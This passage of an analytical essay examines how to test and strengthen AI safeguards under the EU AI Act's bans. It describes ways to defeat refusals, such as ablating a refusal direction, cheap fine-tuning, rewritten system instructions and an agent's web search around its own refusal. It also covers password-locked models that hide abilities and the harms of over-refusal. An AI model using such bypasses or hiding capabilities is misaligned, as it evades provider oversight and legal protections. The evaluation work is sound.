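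Inaccuracy therefore strengthens the case for banning the use of these guesses against individuals, but it would be a poor sole reason for a ban because it would disappear if the models improved. A system that could reliably detect resentment would give an employer a new kind of power over staff, who could no longer keep their opinions to themselves during a meeting. The AI Act's other reason for the ban, the imbalance of power at work, becomes stronger as doubts about the science fade.

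A wrong guess about someone's sexual orientation can be as dangerous as a correct one, because an attacker or a hostile official will act on what he believes. Accuracy often isn't the main issue in social scoring. The town in the European Commission's example, which withdraws benefits partly over late library books, would treat people unfairly even if its records were correct.

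## How can one tell whether a safeguard would hold against a determined user?

Under the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, a provider must be able to show that its safeguards work. But a safeguard that stops a nontechnical user in a chat window may not stop an engineer who has a copy of the model. A test result therefore means little unless the testers report what they could do to the model and how often they got past the safeguard.

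The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent people from eliciting harmful information or actions. That definition leaves out contract terms, which the European Commission relies on heavily for the ban on reading emotions at work. Testers can measure how often a model refuses, but they can't measure how many employers obey a contract clause in the same way.

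### Four levels of access

| Access | Example | What a test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | A recruiter who asks again in other words | Many natural versions of each request |
| Deliberate prompting | An employee who looks up known tricks | Current attacks and a large number of attempts |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | A software firm that adapts a model for job interviews | Training on examples that pass the provider's checks |
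| Possession of the weights | An employer that downloads an open model | Retraining without any checks |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. When a provider offers it as a service, the customer never holds the weights, so the provider can restrict what the customer teaches the model. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) announced that developers could fine-tune GPT-4o with pictures. But OpenAI's guide to the service, *Vision fine-tuning*, says the company scans the pictures and excludes any that show people or faces. Microsoft has listed the same exclusions for its own service. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and began winding it down.

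Somebody who holds the weights can do everything that users at the other three levels can, and no provider can check their training examples or suspend their account. A safeguard that fails against ordinary rewording will therefore fail at every other level, but holding up against rewording is no evidence that it would survive retraining. The deepfake ban clearly covers the first two levels, but whether it covers the other two depends on what "significant technical modification" means, which is unsettled.

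### What to count

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that testers get a model to fulfil. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate usually counts requests, not attempts. If testers try each of 50 requests 100 times and half of the requests work at least once, the rate is 50%, even if the model refused nearly all of the 5,000 attempts.

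Attack success rates are comparable only if the testers had the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the older one on a single answer. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

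The result also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models. One attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the answers were checked only for typical refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when they were judged by a language model that also assessed how specific and convincing they were. The researchers reviewed 50 answers and found that 31 merely restated the request.

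Even a fairly accurate judge can make one model look safer than another. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the reported rate will be

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each model correctly. For the first model, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks (*t*) and 30% of failed ones (*f*) as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. For the second, *t* is 76% and *f* is 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. A judge for the emotion ban would need particular care, because it would have to distinguish "she is frowning" from "she is annoyed".

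A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure how often it refuses lawful, harmless requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, measured refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded risky. Attaching a blank picture clearly changed how readily the models refused in 17 of 22 settings. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the picture raised refusals of harmful requests from 90.1% to 96.8%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 40.0% to 74.1%.

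The researchers used two quantities to separate strictness from good judgement. *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ones, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

separation = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

A higher separation means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower threshold means it refuses more of both. The rates above imply that the picture lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's threshold from about −0.5 to −1.2, making the model much stricter. Its separation also fell, from about 1.5 to 1.2, so it became somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

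A model can also fulfil part of a request. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe pictures that contained harmful written instructions. They counted how often a model completed the harmless part of the task and warned about the rest. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did so 12.9% of the time. Tests of an assistant that describes people should similarly give credit for describing a meeting without guessing anyone's mood.

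If a provider claims to have removed an ability, testers should also measure how many training examples and how much computing time, money and skill it takes to restore it. They can compare this with what it takes to teach the same ability to a similar model that never had it. If the amounts are about equal, the ability was probably removed, but if a handful of examples restores it, it was probably still in the model.

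### Why a refusal doesn't show inability

In *PriCBMs*, Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to list the kinds of private information visible in photos, which people might want to know before they post a picture. On one set of photos, GPT-5.5 refused 74% of the time, Kimi K3 81% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92%, and on another set Gemini refused 99% of the time. The researchers omitted scores for models that refused more than 90% of a set, so Gemini has no score on either. Its refusal rates don't show how well it could do the task.

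The remaining scores are hard to interpret. On the photos it answered from the first set, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 out of 100 when the researchers pooled all the labels, but only 10.4 when they gave each of the 68 categories equal weight. GPT-5.5 may be bad at recognising the rarer categories, or it may have refused most of the photos that contained them. Pei and colleagues warn that these scores don't describe performance on the whole set.

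A change in settings can also hide an ability. When Sun and colleagues tested whether models could link clues about a person, GPT-5 scored 0.50 out of 1 at its low reasoning setting and 0.10 at its high one. Most of the drop probably came from refusals, which rose from 30% to 68%, since more reasoning is unlikely to have made the model that much less capable. At the medium setting, it refused 43% of the English tasks and 56% of the Chinese ones, so a refusal rate in one language is a poor guide to the rate in another.

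### Abilities hidden behind a password

To find out whether a test can reveal a hidden ability, researchers need a model they know is hiding one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training a capable model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as badly as one with 1 billion unless it received the password. The researchers then tried to restore its performance without the password by fine-tuning it.

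On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others as well, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

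Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. In some experiments, the researchers could only mark the model's own answers as right or wrong and reward the right ones. This often worked in programming, but in mathematics the locked model gave so few correct answers that there was little to reward.

The locks may have been unusually easy to undo because the researchers had added most of them to models that were already trained. When they trained very small models from scratch with a lock, restoring the ability took two to four times as many examples, but still not many. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes later locked models whose performance on programming tasks could be restored by fine-tuning but not by prompting. It also describes 2026 work that recovered almost all the hidden performance using only a weaker model to supply examples and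 rewards, though those locked models were not designed to resist such methods.

These results are a strong argument against relying on prompts alone to show that an ability is absent. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and testers can never be sure they have tried every such prompt. If a provider claims that its model can't read emotions, testers should fine-tune a copy on a few hundred labelled faces and see how quickly it improves. This test might also help explain why GPT-5 did so badly at recognising facial expressions. But outsiders would need the provider's cooperation, because the ordinary fine-tuning service would have removed the images of faces.

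None of the locked abilities involved faces or voices, so the number of examples needed for emotion recognition could be quite different. Fine-tuning on many examples may also give a model a new ability instead of unlocking one it already had. This distinction matters to researchers but makes little difference to an employer who has the weights, because the result is a working emotion detector either way.

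### From a refusal rate to a number of answers

Suppose an assistant refuses 98% of requests to judge a job candidate's mood. If it receives one million of these requests, it still answers

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000.

A persistent user also has a good chance. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 35 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51.

Nguyen and colleagues observed a similar effect when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, without any attack. The model fulfilled none of the requests when each was sent once. When they sent each request 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. The researchers estimated about 42% from their own informal reading.

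The 51% is only a rough guide, because attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse some requests almost every time and answer others quite often. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies between requests. The table compares three models that all refuse 98% of first attempts. The third column uses an illustrative Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 9.8.

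| Attempts per request | Every request has a 2% chance | The chance varies, averaging 2% | 2% of requests always work, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 35 | 51% | 27% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 61% | 2% |

Testers can't predict the effect of persistence by trying each request only once. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to estimate the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

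Users can also learn from a refusal and change their next request. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proves that even then, the chance of success in *n* attempts is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the best possible single attempt's chance of success. But *p* may be much higher than the average attempt's chance. If the best wording works 10% of the time, 35 independent attempts with it will succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Once somebody shares that wording, other users can start with it.

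Earlier attempts sometimes affect later ones in ways that help the provider. If it suspends accounts after ten refusals, for example, most users will never reach a 35th attempt. Testers who examine only the model will miss this protection.

### Testing for context

The calculation assumed that every request was about a job candidate, but an assistant often can't tell. Attack tests usually avoid this problem by using requests that should be harmful whoever sends them, but even those are hard to write. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published test had classed as forbidden political activity. They found that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. It is even harder to write tests using questions such as "how does this person feel?", because their lawfulness depends on the setting.

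A better test would keep the video and question the same and change only the setting. Testers could send the request once with no explanation, once as someone worried about a friend, and once as a recruiter assessing a job candidate. A good safeguard would answer the worried friend and refuse the recruiter. If it refused both equally often, it would be reacting to the subject of emotions rather than the setting. Zhang and colleagues' separation measure could express the difference as one number, treating the friend's requests as harmless.

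*Steering to Say No* (2026) studies models whose permitted topics depend on where they are deployed. It measures refusals separately for questions inside and outside the permitted scope, then combines them into one score. For a legal ban, the separate rates are more useful because the combined score doesn't distinguish between helping a recruiter break the law and refusing a blind user's permitted request.

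A request without an explanation has no correct answer, since either a recruiter or a friend could have sent it. Testers should report results for these requests separately and not count every answer as a failure. A recruiter can also pretend to be a friend, which no test of single answers can detect.

Testing the whole service could reveal more. Testers could upload 50 staged interviews from one account over a week, ask the same question about each, and see whether the provider notices. A provider that missed this wouldn't necessarily have broken the law. Testers could also report the account and see whether the provider acts.

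An ordinary attack success rate is a fairly good measure for the bans on biometric categorisation and (leaving consent aside) sexual deepfakes, because whether either ban is breached depends little on the setting. It is nearly useless for the ban on social scoring, because most of the evidence of a breach lies outside the model's answer.

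## How well does training a model to refuse hold up?

Refusal training stops most people who ask a forbidden question plainly, but it is weaker against people who look for a way around it. It also wasn't designed around the EU's bans. In 2023, more than a year before those bans applied, OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse many questions about people in photos. Its concerns included privacy, bias and, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, laws that require consent for using biometric data. Models may therefore refuse requests that the AI Act allows, such as naming a politician in a holiday photo, and still fulfil requests that it forbids employers to make.

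### How the training works

The provider first writes a policy on what the model should refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec, the company's current policy, its formal framework for model behaviour. Under the rules for GPT-4V, the model had to refuse three kinds of question about people. The first asked it to identify someone, which included saying whether two pictures showed the same person. The second asked about sensitive traits such as age and race. The third asked for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that the picture and text don't justify, such as which of two people is more dangerous.

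The provider then collects requests that break the policy and pairs each with the reply it wants. For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI had people review its testers' prompts before training on them. To cover requests for help with crimes, it made new examples by replacing the most harmful words in a written request with pictures, such as a photo of a knife. It also varied the standing instructions accompanying these examples so that the refusals wouldn't depend on one set of instructions.

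Next comes fine-tuning. The model receives a request *x* and learns to predict the desired reply one piece at a time. If *yₜ* is the *t*-th piece of that reply, training reduces

loss = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*).

Refusal training makes a model more likely to apologize instead of answering when it is shown a photo of a senator and asked "who is this?", but the training objective does not require it to forget the senator's name.

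Finally, the model writes replies of its own, people or other models grade them, and further training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The grading has to penalise needless refusals as well as forbidden answers, since otherwise the model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Suppose the penalty is *a* for answering a forbidden request and *b* for refusing a lawful one, and the model estimates a probability *p* that the request is forbidden. Answering costs *a* × *p* on average, and refusing costs *b* × (1 − *p*), so the model does best by refusing when

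*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If a provider considers a forbidden answer nine times as bad as a needless refusal, its model should refuse any request that is more than 10% likely to be forbidden. Suppose that one in 100 people who upload a video and ask "how does this person feel?" is a recruiter or teacher whose request is forbidden. The model should then answer all 100, including the forbidden request, unless the provider considers one forbidden answer worse than 99 needless refusals. Better training can't solve this, because nothing in the request identifies the user as a recruiter or teacher.

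### OpenAI's results from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in public collections of celebrity photos, pictures of members of Congress and, as examples of less public people, photos of its own employees. The trained model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

That zero describes the model's behaviour, not its ability. In Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the technology could recognise the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other people who worked there. So when the model refused to name an employee from a single photo, it probably couldn't have named them anyway. The celebrities and politicians were the real test of whether it would withhold a name it knew.

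In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4V also refused every request for an ungrounded inference. The company wanted these refusals to be short, and the share that met its standard rose from 7.5% to 50%.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, could also process sound, so OpenAI extended the training to voices. The rules were more precise than those for photos. The model had to refuse to identify a speaker by voice, but it could use a name spoken in the recording or say who originally said a famous line. It had to refuse to guess a speaker's race, religious beliefs, politics or sexual preference, but it could describe an accent if it hedged. The rule against guessing these traits is close to the EU's later ban on biometric categorisation. OpenAI's examples of forbidden guesses don't include emotions.

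OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares an early version of the model with the released one. The share of correct refusals to identify a speaker rose from 83% to 98%. The share of permitted questions answered correctly also rose, from 70% to 83%, so the model wasn't just refusing more of everything, though it still failed on about one permitted question in six. On personal traits, the share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. That figure combines refusing the forbidden guesses with safely answering the permitted questions, so we can't tell from it how many of the remaining mistakes were forbidden guesses.

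These tests mostly measured how the models handled plain requests. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published separate results for requests designed to get around the refusals:

| Share of photo requests handled correctly | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, plain request | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identifying a person, adversarial request | 77% | 95% | 88% |
| Ungrounded inference, plain request | 95% | 99% | 95% |
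| Ungrounded inference, adversarial request | 82% | 92% | 81% |

All three models correctly handled every plain request to identify someone, but their results on adversarial requests differed a lot. If a provider published only the first row, customers would have no reason to prefer o3 to o1. Even o3 failed on one adversarial request in 20, and a user who can keep trying will have a higher chance of success than that.

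### Where the laboratories disagree

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the simplest published rule. *Vision*, its current guide for developers, says that Claude refuses to name people in images. The guide makes no exception for public figures.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In 2023 it asked publicly whether models should identify well-known people, such as the mathematician Alan Turing, from their pictures. Its o-series models still refused to identify people in April 2025. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes between public and private people, but only for information about them, not for their faces. For example, the model may give out a mayor's office phone number but not the mayor's personal one.

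OpenAI seems to have relaxed its models' refusals to name people in images, at least for some famous people. Its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including trouble with chess positions and upside-down text, but none concerns naming people. In *Mandela-Bench*, GPT-5.6 recognised most of the people it was shown.

Google's and Meta's models have named people more readily. Gemini 3.8 Flash also recognised most of the people in that benchmark. Meta's assistant offered to name a child in a video, which Meta later called a mistake.

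These differences matter little under Article 5 of the AI Act, which doesn't forbid an ordinary user from asking who a celebrity is. The rules for customers are closer to the Act. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, use nearly the same words as Article 5 to forbid inferring emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. They forbid live biometric identification in public spaces for everyone, not only the police. They also forbid classifying people by their behaviour, traits or biometric data, which covers more than the EU's bans on social scoring and biometric categorisation.

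These rules are for people, though, and a model may still answer a request that breaks them. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* mentions "certain technical safeguards" but tells customers they are expected to comply with the law themselves.

The Model Spec helps explain why. If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should normally assume it is good and help. The model should never ask about the user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. But if the user reveals an illicit purpose, it should refuse, even if it would have given someone else the same information. A recruiter who mentions that the woman in the video is a job candidate should therefore get a refusal, at least where reading her emotions is illegal, while a recruiter who doesn't will probably get an answer.

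OpenAI acknowledges that some misuse is hard to prevent through the model's behaviour, because it depends on what people do with the answer afterwards. The EU's bans on emotion recognition and social scoring have this problem. Having the model ask "is this for work?" would at least warn a recruiter who didn't know the law, but everyone else would have to answer the question too.

### The same pictures with different instructions

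The laboratories' different approaches were easy to see in July 2025, when six models faced the same request to name any notable people in four pictures. One picture showed somebody who wasn't famous, and no model named him. The other three gave these results:

| Model | Barack Obama | Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | Four actors on a film poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Named | Both named | All named |
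| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Named | Both named | Gave the characters' names |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Named | Both named, in the wrong order | Wrong names |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | Named | Only Zuckerberg correct | Wrong names |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Described the scene only | Described the scene only | Described the scene only |

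GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 then received the same pictures with different standing instructions, which any developer who builds on these models can write. Both now named Obama, Zuckerberg, Chan and all four actors, although Claude swapped two of the actors' names. For the less famous person, GPT-4.1 replied that it didn't know who he was, and Claude again only described him.

Four pictures are far too few to estimate how often this would work, and newer models may resist it better. But the result is strong evidence that the names were already available to both models when they refused, because nobody had retrained either model or given it new information about the people in the pictures. The street photo of Zuckerberg and Chan also had no film title to help, though the models may have remembered the photo itself.

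OpenAI has tried to limit what a developer's instructions can do by training its models to put OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. In its April 2025 tests, when OpenAI's instructions conflicted with a developer's, o3 followed OpenAI's 86% of the time and o4-mini 68%. These results suggest that a developer who wants to override a refusal will sometimes succeed, though the tests weren't about faces.

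An agent can also get around its own refusal by searching the web. *Contextual identity laundering* describes a 2026 test in which a user showed Claude Opus 4.6 photos of five public figures. Claude refused to name two of them, but their names appeared in the summary of its reasoning, which the user could read. It named a third in its first reply after searching the web for details from the picture, including the T-shirt on the person next to her. The other two photos contained few clues, and neither person's name appeared anywhere.

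The test was small and had no control group. Its author concludes that Claude probably worked from clues such as tattoos and conference signs rather than recognising the faces. If so, Claude may have followed its training fairly literally by declining to identify anyone from a face and then looking for another way to help.

Claude also gave contradictory explanations, citing a lack of ability in one reply and a safety policy in another. Models' accounts of their own refusals are generally poor evidence. In *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o often refused to say whether a person from a labelled reference photo appeared in another picture. Asked why, it replied that this was a deliberate safeguard, which is plausible, and that examples or added text couldn't get past it. GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, stopped refusing after only a change of instructions.

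### Why refusals are easy to remove

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined what refusal training changes inside 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points separately for harmful and harmless requests, then took the difference between the two averages to get a direction in that space.

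Researchers found that removing a direction linked to refusal from a model's internal state mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and hardly changed its other abilities. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests as well. In the models they tested, refusal works rather like a switch that is separate from the knowledge it protects. Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent without collecting any examples of forbidden answers.

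Retraining a model can also remove its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though by less. A software firm that adapts a model for job interviews could therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to, and should test them again before releasing the product.

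Both studies used harmful written requests, not questions about faces or voices, so they don't show how many examples it would take to make a model name people in photos. But providers use similar methods to teach models not to identify people, and there is no obvious reason why that training should be much harder to remove. The experiments with password-locked models also support this, since a single good example often restored most of a hidden ability.

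A provider can manage this weakness when it runs the model on its own servers, because it can decide who may fine-tune the model and on what. OpenAI's service, for example, excluded pictures of faces. Nobody can impose such limits on a downloaded copy. If an open-weights model refuses to judge employees' moods, an employer could remove that refusal in an afternoon or hire someone to do it.

The employer may not need to. The open-weight models Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named Obama without persuasion. Open models also answered readily in many of the emotion recognition tests. The more basic problem with these models is that nobody trained them to refuse.

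### Refusing people who have done nothing wrong

Providers can usually make a model refuse more forbidden requests if they let it refuse more lawful ones too. In OpenAI's April 2025 tests of image generation, a small gain in safety came with many more needless refusals. When o3 decided which requests to pass on to the image generator, the system avoided unsafe results 98% of the time, compared with 96% with GPT-4o, but it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 86%. The test used deliberately difficult requests, so ordinary users would have seen fewer refusals.

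OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* says that training a model to refuse the right requests is "an ongoing challenge". When given text and images together, GPT-4.5 was about as safe as GPT-4o and o1 but more likely to refuse needlessly.

Training data that contains unfounded suspicions about users can make a model refuse more often. Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks*, studied requests in which the picture and the question each look harmless but may be risky together. A video of a job interview with a question about the person's mood would be a similar case. They gave a small open model notes about what each user might intend, taken from an existing training set. The share of its replies with a refusal in the first sentence rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, because some notes contained made-up bad motives or the worst reading of an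 ambiguous request.

The researchers then wrote new notes based only on the visible evidence, leaving unresolved questions open. First-sentence refusals fell to 12.1%, and 41.7% of replies were both safe and helpful, compared with 11.7% with the old notes and 25.0% with no notes. Notes written for other requests didn't help, so the improvement came from accurate information about the particular case.

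Deng and colleagues also trained a model to behave as if it had the new notes when it didn't. Training on 1,447 examples raised the share of safe and helpful replies on two standard tests from 43.9% to 53.5%, but nearly half the replies still failed. A provider could use the same approach to teach a model that "she is one of our candidates" is evidence that the user is a recruiter, and that an office in the background isn't.

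Blind people suffer much of the harm from needless refusals. Be My Eyes began testing its GPT-4V assistant in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people, and by September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* describes how Jonathan Mosen, an early user, learned from the caption of a social media picture only that it showed a happy woman with blond hair, while ChatGPT could also describe her clothes. Then the app stopped telling him about faces. According to Deccan Herald, Mosen felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. OpenAI was blurring faces at the time, but a trained refusal would have left him equally uninformed.

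A description without names solves only part of this problem. A sighted person who walks into a meeting sees at once that her boss is there and looks annoyed. A blind colleague might learn from an assistant that a man in a grey suit is frowning, which is of limited use if she doesn't know who he is. Supplying photos of the people she knows could help, but GPT-4o avoided that kind of comparison too. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped to let blind people identify others someday, while addressing concerns about privacy and bias.

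There are also good reasons for caution, since the other people in the room haven't agreed to have an AI identify them, and a blind user may be unable to notice a wrong name. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was given an obscured photo that included the actor Leonardo DiCaprio, and it named the people in it as the politician Nigel Farage and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. It gave different names when asked again. Such errors are a reason for the model to admit uncertainty, which is a much milder step than refusing every request. When a blind person wants to know which of her friends has arrived, refusing also does little to protect the friends, because any sighted guest could tell her.

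OpenAI has since moved from flat refusals to "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that this made the model both safer and considerably more helpful than o3. Claude Sonnet 4 did something similar when it described the street scene without naming Zuckerberg and Chan. Describing a frown without interpreting it would likewise help Mosen more than an apology, though a manager could still have a second model infer the emotion from the description.

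### What refusals still prevent

Most people who ask a model about somebody's face are probably curious or trying to get through a pile of job interviews, rather than determined to break a rule, and haven't considered that the law might forbid the question. A refusal delays them by a few seconds and may alert them to the ban. If it mentions the ban, a recruiter who carries on can no longer claim ignorance.

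A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose o3 receives a million requests for ungrounded inferences about people in photos, and 1% of them use some trick. At the rates OpenAI reported, the model would wrongly answer about

990,000 × 0.01 + 10,000 × 0.08 = 9,900 + 800 = 10,700

requests. Without refusal training it might answer nearly all of them. More than nine in ten of the remaining failures would come from people who asked plainly, simply because there are so many of them. The true share of tricky requests is unknown, but unless it is much higher than 1%, a provider would prevent more forbidden answers by raising the success rate on plain requests from 99% to 99.9% than by defeating every trick.

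The same training can stop a model from volunteering judgements. Contract terms can't prevent these judgements, because the user hasn't done anything wrong. For example, an early version of GPT-4V commented on a woman's weight in response to a request for advice, which the released version declined. Meta could also have trained its assistant never to offer the names of children, a feature few parents would have missed.

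Refusal training is therefore most useful for the ban on biometric categorisation, where the forbidden request is usually easy to recognise and few people have a good reason to make it. A provider that already trains its model to refuse guesses about intelligence or criminality can add sexual orientation and religion with little extra work. It should also test indirect versions of the request, since Datta and colleagues found that image models which refused to guess who was gay would still edit a person to "look gay".

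## Can a model be kept from learning the ability in the first place?

If a model never learned which face belongs to which politician, it doesn't need to refuse to identify them, and users can't get the answer by rewording the question. Data filtering is meant to prevent that learning by removing material from the training data. It works best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the data, such as the names of famous people. Reading moods is a different kind of ability, and the EU's bans focus much more on that than on naming celebrities.

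### From a definition to a test

Suppose a provider wants a model that can describe a news photo but can't identify the people in it from their faces. The provider first has to define which training data to remove. The caption "Angela Merkel arrives in Brussels" links a name to a face, but an article about Merkel's policies doesn't, so the article can stay.

The provider then has to find such captions in an enormous collection without much computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, faced this problem when they tried to train language models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. According to the project's web page, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a simple program searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms. Fewer than one document in ten contained two or more of them. The researchers either deleted those documents or passed them to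 a small classifier that judged what they were about. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

A detector that does well in a test can still make a bad filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study for Anthropic, compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions was the most accurate method on artificial test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter. A smaller classifier trained on labelled examples worked better. It lowered the score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from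 guessing.

Next, the provider deletes or rewrites what it has found. Deleting a whole web page because of one dangerous caption also removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens (words or parts of words) instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. For the same loss of medical ability, their models kept more ability in biology than models trained with whole documents removed. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

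Short passages matter because models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments of French quoted in English documents. A model could similarly learn to match a face to a name that appears halfway down a page about something else.

Finally, the provider trains the model on the remaining data and tests it twice, once for the unwanted ability and once for everything else. A model that can't name Merkel from a photo should still be able to describe her jacket and answer written questions about her career.

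### Safe-LLaVA

Kim and colleagues applied this process to descriptions of people. The LLaVA data consist of about 558,000 captions and 665,000 examples, mostly questions paired with answers. GPT-4o searched all of them for references to age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. If a question asked about a trait, GPT-4o replaced the answer with a standard refusal. If an answer mentioned a trait nobody had asked about, GPT-4o rewrote it, so "A young Asian man is reading a book" became "A person is reading a book". Everything else stayed the same.

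Kim and colleagues then checked 500 random examples by hand and found biometric details in 146. GPT-4o had correctly fixed 132 of these, or 90.4%, which the researchers treat as an upper bound on correct fixes. It had missed five and flagged nine without fixing them. These 14 failures are only 2.8% of the sample, but at that rate about 19,000 of the 665,000 examples would still reveal a trait. GPT-4o had also flagged 28 examples that contained no biometric details, which is 5.6% of the sample, or 7.9% of the examples it should have left alone.

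To measure the effect, the researchers built a test called PRISM from 2,200 pictures of people. Some prompts are direct questions about a trait, some add "Don't refuse to answer", and others are just requests for a description. The table compares a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, the same model trained on the cleaned data, and two commercial models. Other language models judged the replies.

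| | LLaVA-v1.5 | Safe-LLaVA | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a direct question | 9.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Refused when told not to | 7.1% | 96.3% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Revealed a trait in a description | 93.7% | 8.4% | 63.8% | 95.2% |

GPT-4o refused every direct question about biometric details but included the same kind of information in nearly two thirds of its descriptions. This is good evidence that cleaning the data can prevent disclosures that refusals often miss. Instructions were no substitute for cleaning the data either. The ordinary LLaVA model refused only 2.4% of direct questions even when the researchers told it not to reveal biometric details.

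The cleaned model did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests, and slightly better on some. But one set of these tests included no people, the subject on which one would expect the cleaned model to do worse. A blind user who wants to know whether the visitor at her door is her elderly father or her teenage neighbour would get little help from the answer "a person".

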